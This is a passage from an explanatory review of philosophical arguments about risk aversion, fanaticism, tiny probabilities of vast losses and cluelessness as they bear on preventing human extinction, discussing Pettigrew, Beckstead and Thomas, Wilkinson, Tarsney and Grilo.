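According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. With that exponent, someone who gives the happy future more than about a 5% chance should still try to prevent extinction. If the miserable future is a tenth as likely as the happy one, the threshold rises to about 23%. Many people who worry about extinction give the happy future a higher chance than that, so Pettigrew's one-in-100,000 figure matters at least as much as his decision theory.

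Pettigrew's conclusion also requires a very long horizon. If the exponent is 1.5 and the middling future keeps its value, the donor should prefer the Happy Future Fund when the two extreme futures would last less than about 140 million years. If they would last longer, the possible misery outweighs the loss of the middling future to extinction. For this donor, counting more of the future weakens the case against ruin.

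### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that even a very risk-averse person has better options than making extinction more likely. Someone who fears a long miserable future could work directly against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. If two actions reduce the chance of misery equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

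They also doubt that painless extinction is achievable. A voluntary movement would need everyone to stop having children. The more realistic routes, such as weapons or uncontrolled AI, could leave survivors in the terrible future the donor wanted to prevent. This seems a strong practical reply, though it would not apply to someone who could be sure of a painless extinction.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a stranger problem with the theory itself. Suppose life on Earth and on another planet will share the same fate, with a 70% chance of utopia and a 30% chance of dystopia. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², and values of 100 and −100, this gamble is worth −2 on either planet, so extinction, worth 0, seems slightly better. If humanity dies out now, the other planet's gamble goes ahead. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to stop civilization there, and will then end its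 own as well. Waiting might therefore avoid a gamble that is worse than extinction under the theory, yet its risk-weighted value is −15.5, lower than the −2 from dying out now. This is because adding a possible middle outcome, extinction on both planets, reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia.

Other replies concern the claim that everyone should adopt humanity's caution. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that a duty not to expose people to serious danger without their consent would explain the intuition about the climber more naturally than a duty to copy those people's attitude to risk, though they do not claim either duty exists. They also point out that a decision can change who will exist and how cautious those people will be. Suppose parents could have a child now who would face large risks and grow up cautious, or a different child later who would have a safe life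 and grow up daring. Each child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other child. If the parents must follow the attitude of whichever child they have, either choice will be wrong.

Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means considering what each person's own prospects are worth to them. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies a shared attitude to risk to the totals. Mogensen illustrates the difference with two ways of dividing lottery prizes between Afryea and Beom-seok. On every ticket, the second way either leaves their prizes unchanged or swaps them, so the total stays the same. But it gives Afryea a certain million dollars instead of a gamble with a small risk of nothing, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million instead of an 11% chance of one million. Both people prefer the second way, but Pettigrew's method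 ranks the two equally.

Mogensen's alternative cannot easily rescue the argument for extinction. Someone who is never born in some outcomes has no welfare level in them, so their overall prospects are undefined. Some philosophers assign a welfare of zero to people who never exist, which would avoid the problem, but Mogensen finds that view incredible.

### Aversion to making no difference

People sometimes call spending on extinction prevention risky because the money will probably achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. Donating it to prevent extinction might have a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving humanity, while donating it to a health charity would very probably do a modest amount of good. Evie may prefer the health charity even if she believes the other donation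 has a higher expected value.

Greaves and colleagues point out that this is aversion to risk in the difference Evie makes. Someone averse to risk in how well the world goes might well have a stronger reason to prevent extinction, though Greaves and colleagues say this kind of aversion can also weaken that reason.

Being risk-averse about one's own contribution can lead to a worse choice for the world. Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One action would make it worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails, and another would make it worth 10 on heads and 25 on tails. The second is better for the world, because both actions give an even chance of 10, and its other outcome is 25 rather than 20. But the first action always adds 10, while the second adds either nothing or 25. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of what they add would choose the first.

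The problem can be worse when many people think this way. Suppose a million people could each lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Together they would lower it by one percentage point, which is worth 10,000 expected years of welfare if the future is worth a million years. But each person's effort would almost certainly make no difference, so they might all choose something more dependable and together lose those 10,000 years.

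Greaves and colleagues find a similar problem with aversion to ambiguity, which means preferring gambles whose probabilities are well established. Some health programmes have good evidence behind them, whereas estimates of the effect of most work against human-made extinction risks are largely guesswork. But the total risk of extinction is also very uncertain, and working to reduce it need not make the world's prospects any more ambiguous. Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who want their own efforts to succeed may be seeking a meaningful life, which is understandable but different from wanting the world to go as well as possible.

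Such a person's answer can also depend on which option counts as doing nothing, even when the possible futures and their probabilities are the same. Suppose the future is worth two million years. Introducing the policy with a one-in-a-million risk will almost certainly add a year of welfare but might cause an enormous loss, so the person refuses. If the policy is already in force, repealing it will almost certainly remove a year and has only a tiny chance of saving humanity, so the same person may keep it.

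Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case against ruin only under certain conditions.

| Kind of risk aversion | When it favours avoiding ruin | When it favours accepting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing extra total welfare less and less | Ruin is otherwise very unlikely | Ruin may well come soon anyway |
| Giving worse outcomes extra weight | Extinction is the worst outcome and survival is otherwise likely | Survival could lead to something much worse than extinction |
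| Aversion to risk in one's own difference | The choice is whether to create a new danger | The choice is whether to pay to reduce an existing one |

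## Should tiny probabilities of vast losses decide what we do?

Under the basic rule, every risk of ruin matters, however small. If the future is worth 10^22 years of present-day welfare, as Newberry's estimate implies, an added one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin means an expected loss of ten billion of those years. A government should then refuse a policy with that risk even if it would certainly give everyone alive a million extra years of good life.

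*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) quotes a similar calculation by Bostrom, who assumed only a 1% chance that a future civilization could support 10^52 lives. Even so, he calculated that lowering existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be far better than saving a billion people. Many people who accept the basic rule for ordinary risks think the reasoning has gone wrong by this point.

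### Three unattractive options

It is hard to say where the reasoning fails. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of giving 10^50,000 years.

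Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: for any sure good, however large, and any probability, however small, the theory prefers that probability of some much larger good.
- Timidity: the theory sometimes turns down an increase in the payoff, however enormous, to avoid a very slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: the theory sometimes ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

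If a theory is not timid, a big enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Repeating the trade brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble must rank above the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless.

Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But then every ticket is worse than some other ticket, so the person has no best choice. Beckstead and Thomas set this option aside and focus on the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity.

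### The case for accepting long shots

Most philosophers call recklessness fanaticism, and few defend it, but Wilkinson (2022) does in *In defense of fanaticism*. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria, or on research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours preventing the death when the research has a one in 10^100 chance of success. But he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

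His arguments do not assume that expected value is the right standard. One starts from the principle that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same number should not change which gamble is better. Anyone who keeps this principle but rejects fanaticism must accept that, for some pair of probabilities as close together as we like, an astronomical payoff at the lower probability is no better than a trivial payoff at the higher one.

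Even if Wilkinson is right, fanaticism does not settle how much a one-in-a-trillion risk matters, because it requires only that some payoff be large enough to outweigh the sure gain. Someone who squares probabilities, as Buchak's theory allows, is a fanatic in this sense. But they would give up a sure year of welfare for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long future only if that future were worth more than 10^24 years of welfare, a hundred times the value based on Newberry's estimate.

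### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) recommends this, partly because people live only once and make too few choices for extreme long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on countless choices by many people, so the long shots can average out. That reply is less convincing for extinction, because everyone's choices affect the same single future.

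The philosopher Nick Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. He concludes that if we may ignore outcomes with zero probability, we may also ignore outcomes with a probability slightly above zero. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would need its own margin of error, which would let us ignore slightly larger probabilities, and so on until we could ignore everything.

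It is also unclear which probabilities count as small. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each extremely unlikely. Ignoring all of these would mean ignoring the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting. It ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some total probability at each end, except when breaking ties.

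Tail discounting rarely justifies ignoring a small risk of extinction. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and humanity already faces a one-in-six chance of extinction. Extinction is then far too probable to be ignored as part of the tail, so an extra one-in-a-trillion risk counts in full. The rule would ignore that extra risk only if humanity otherwise faced almost no risk of extinction. Tarsney points out that real choices about extinction nearly always involve a small change in a middling probability. Voting is similar, since one vote slightly changes the chances of a candidate who might win anyway.

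Tail discounting can still matter by lowering *V*. If most of the future's expected value comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling billions of galaxies, tail discounting excludes that possibility, and the expected value that remains is much smaller. It doesn't lower *V* in this way for someone who thinks a vast future is fairly likely.

Ignoring small risks one at a time is also dangerous when there are many of them. A hundred million separate risks of one in a billion add up to almost a 10% chance of ruin. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of ignoring small probabilities leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, notes that it is hard to find a view that rules out most work for the distant future without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

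### Putting a ceiling on value

Another approach counts extra welfare for less and less, so that total value approaches a ceiling. The risk-averse planner described earlier, who scores a history with total welfare *W* at −1/*W*, does this. The table gives the highest extra risk of ruin this planner would accept for a one-year gain if the future is worth 10^22 years.

| Chance of ruin soon anyway | Expected value | Ceiling, past worth 1,000 years | Ceiling, past worth a trillion years |
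|---|---|---|---|
| None | one in 10^22 | one in 10^41 | one in 10^32 |
| One in a million | one in 10^22 | one in a billion | one in 10^18 |
| One in six | one in 8 × 10^21 | one in 5,000 | one in 5 trillion |

As before, the planner tolerates more danger when ruin may come soon anyway. With a one-in-six chance of ruin and a past worth 1,000 years, the planner can readily accept the one-in-a-trillion risk. But in a perfectly safe world, the planner is far more extreme in avoiding risk than someone who maximises expected value.

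The last column shows a stranger problem, which is that the risk the planner accepts can depend on events nobody can now affect. Suppose astronomers discovered that a long-dead civilization in another galaxy had enjoyed a trillion years' worth of welfare. The highest risk the planner would accept on Earth would fall from one in 5,000 to one in 5 trillion. Beckstead and Thomas show that all timid theories depend on remote events in some similar way, at least for goods that can exist far away. Wilkinson makes the same objection using ancient Egypt, arguing that nobody should need to study Egyptology to decide how much risk to take today.

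Beckstead and Thomas also show that timid theories imply odd choices on a smaller scale. They start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the rescue so that it saves 10,000 lives if it works, but has a 1% failure rate and saves 999 if it fails. This seems clearly better. The next version saves 100,000 if it works and 998 if it fails, and so on. After 1,000 steps, a successful rescue saves 10^1,003 people and a failed one saves nobody. A timid theory can rank this below the original rescue only by rejecting one of the steps, even though each step saves ten times as many people if the rescue works and only one fewer in the unlikely event that it fails.

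### When the rest of the universe is uncertain

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a limit on fanaticism that relies on stochastic dominance and does not need a threshold or a ceiling. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Almost everyone agrees that we should not choose a dominated option.

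By itself, this principle does not rank a sure year against a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast future, because the sure option is more likely to produce at least one year and the gamble is more likely to produce at least a billion. But the total value of the world also includes everything the choice doesn't affect, such as the past and any life in other galaxies, and nobody knows how much that is worth.

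Suppose our uncertainty about this background follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with very heavy tails, and half of the probability lies within a trillion years' worth of welfare of the middle value. An extra year then raises the chance that the world's total exceeds the middle value by about one in three trillion, because the background will rarely fall short by less than a year. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast future raises that chance by one in two trillion, because the background is below the middle value half the time, and the vast future would then lift the total above it. If the future is large enough, the gamble also gives a better chance of exceeding every other value. It therefore dominates the sure year, and even someone who rejects expected value should choose it.

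According to Wilkinson, a Cauchy background has this effect if its spread is at least the sure gain divided by the probability of the long shot. Tarsney argues that reasonable people are uncertain enough about the universe for the result to cover many gambles with probabilities of one in a billion, and probably some with much smaller ones. When the probability is small enough, neither option dominates, and people are free to ignore the long shot. For example, they could generally refuse Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands their wallet in return for an absurdly large and improbable reward.

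This compromise has an awkward consequence. Suppose the gamble dominates only because of background uncertainty about how much welfare people enjoyed in the ancient Indus Valley. If years of archaeology gave you the exact figure, the gamble would no longer dominate, whatever the figure was, and if you reject fanaticism you might then prefer the sure gain. Under the compromise, you should still take the gamble now, even though you know that any possible discovery would change your mind. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism itself.

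Tarsney argues in a later paper that rationality may require neither fanaticism nor its opposite. People could reasonably have no settled preference between some sure gains and some long shots. He considers spending on extinction prevention a borderline case under his principle because the answer depends on the actual probabilities and stakes.

### How long does an avoided extinction matter?

Those probabilities include the chance that preventing ruin makes a lasting difference. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney models this with *r*, the yearly rate at which later events cancel the benefit, through a later extinction or the arrival of a replacement civilization. He thinks the yearly rate is at most one in a million for replacements and at most 1% for later catastrophes.

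Let *p* be the amount by which an action raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The action's long-term value is

*p* × ∫ [*v*_E + *v*_S *n*(*t*)] *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*.

Here *v*_E is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, *v*_S is the yearly value of each settled star system, and *n*(*t*) is the number of those systems *t* years after the first thousand. The exponential term is the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the action's effect. The integral runs from the end of the first thousand years until the universe can no longer support life. If nobody settles space, *n*(*t*) is always zero, the integral ends when Earth becomes uninhabitable, and the value is roughly *p* × *v*_E/*r*.

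Tarsney's cautious value for *p*, two in 100 trillion for a million dollars, comes from a guess about labour. If all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could surely raise its chances by at least one percentage point, and a million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work. With this value of *p*, preventing extinction beats public health only if the cancellation rate is below the limits given earlier, about 1.35 in 10,000 a year if people settle space and 1.2 in 100 million a year if they stay on Earth.

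The second threshold is hard to meet, but it depends heavily on the pessimistic guess. If a million dollars bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement, and the Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much welfare as now, preventing extinction would be the better choice at any rate below about 0.6% a year, even if humanity never settled space.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by giving small probabilities to more optimistic assumptions. He otherwise assumes that humanity stays on Earth with a cancellation rate of 0.1% a year. The table shows the least that extinction prevention could be worth if public health programmes are worth 1.

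| Optimistic assumptions | Probability | Value of extinction prevention |
|---|---|---|
| People settle space | one in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| They also face a cancellation rate of at most one in a million a year | one in a million | 47 |
| People settle space and use the energy of whole stars to run happy digital minds | one in a billion | 1,110 |
| All of these | one in a trillion | 158 billion |

Extinction prevention therefore comes out far ahead of public health, but mainly because of scenarios that Tarsney accepts may be extremely unlikely. He estimates that on some reasonable views, its advantage could depend on scenarios with a combined probability of one in 10^18 or less. On more optimistic views, public health might come out ahead only if someone ignored probabilities as large as one in 100 million. One reviewer of the paper would have put the chance of very fast space travel or star-powered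 minds as low as one in 10^1,000. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that no evidence settles the matter.

### Can anyone know which choice is safer?

All these calculations assume that we can tell which option makes ruin less likely. The objection from cluelessness is that we usually can't. Tarsney quotes an early version by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody acting rationally would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". Philip Tetlock later found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within five years, though it stayed somewhat above it. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts covering more than a century that could be used to measure accuracy.

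Unpredictable effects are not always a problem. Driving to work today rather than tomorrow changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born. One of those people might cause a catastrophe or prevent one. But we have no more reason to expect either outcome from driving today than from driving tomorrow, so the possibilities cancel out in expected value.

Tiny chances of vast gains and losses do not cancel out when we have different reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them. Suppose a new vaccine technology might stop a deadly disease but might also help someone create one. If the evidence allows for anything between a two-in-a-trillion fall in extinction risk and a one-in-a-trillion rise, it doesn't determine which choice has the higher expected value. A longer future makes this worse because it multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss equally. Barnett's case against delaying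 AI relies partly on this kind of unpredictability.

The usual reply is that extinction is an exception, because we can know its effects will last without predicting the details. Ord pointed out that many improvements would have come later anyway, and Tarsney likewise expects later events to cancel the effects of extinction prevention less often than those of political reform. To count the distant benefits of preventing an extinction, we need to know that survival is better on average than extinction, but we don't need to know what people will do in the year one million.

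That answers the doubt about how long the effect lasts, but we may still not know which choice is safer. Deflecting an asteroid on course for the Earth clearly lowers the risk of extinction. A tax reform could raise or lower that risk, and a claim that it raises the risk by one in a trillion would mean very little. The long-horizon argument is therefore most useful when there is a specific way for the choice to cause or prevent ruin.

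### Would survivors have a long future?

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, doubts that the benefits of reducing risk last, even when the risk is extinction. In the usual calculation, if a dollar lowers the risk by about two in ten trillion and the future holds 1.4 × 10^52 lives in expectation, each dollar saves about 3 × 10^39 lives. But this assumes that preventing extinction makes all later futures more likely, including the very largest. Grilo thinks it mostly replaces the worst futures with slightly better ones, such as one where people die out a little later.

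As an illustration, Grilo assumes that an intervention's effect on the probability of each future shrinks exponentially with the number of lives in it. The effect on the probability of a future with 10^52 lives is then so close to zero that it remains negligible even when multiplied by the number of lives.

The weakest part of the argument is its choice of unit. Grilo's formula counts value in single lives, so the effect shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional life. This implies that the chance that preventing extinction would lead to even a hundred more lives is less than one in 10^43, which can't be right when eight billion people are already alive. If the effect instead shrank by that factor for every 10^52 lives, it would still be about a quarter of its full size for a future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the unit chosen.

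There is also little reason to expect that reducing extinction risk now has less effect when the potential future is larger. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of lasting a million years, and someone removes a 1% risk of extinction this decade. If later dangers stay the same, the chance of lasting a million years rises to 10.1%, and the chance of lasting a billion years rises in the same proportion. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Grilo, compares this with medical care at birth. Birth is about a millionth of a person's life, but preventing a death then can add decades.

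Grilo accepts that removing a 1% risk of instant destruction would be worth 1% of the future, but thinks such a risk would be practically impossible to remove. Grilo is therefore disputing how large *p* can be, not how much survival is worth. Cotton-Barratt agrees that preventing extinction might not save astronomical value, but mainly because humanity may never have had a realistic chance of an astronomical future. Thorstad's argument about persistently high risk gives one reason to think so.

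Another commenter, finm, suggests that some ways of preventing extinction might also rule out the best futures. A castaway who waits two months for certain rescue instead of risking a dangerous voyage may survive with permanently damaged health. Similarly, if a safety measure raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 91% but makes the future 2% less valuable, it lowers the future's expected value by about 1%, however long that future is.
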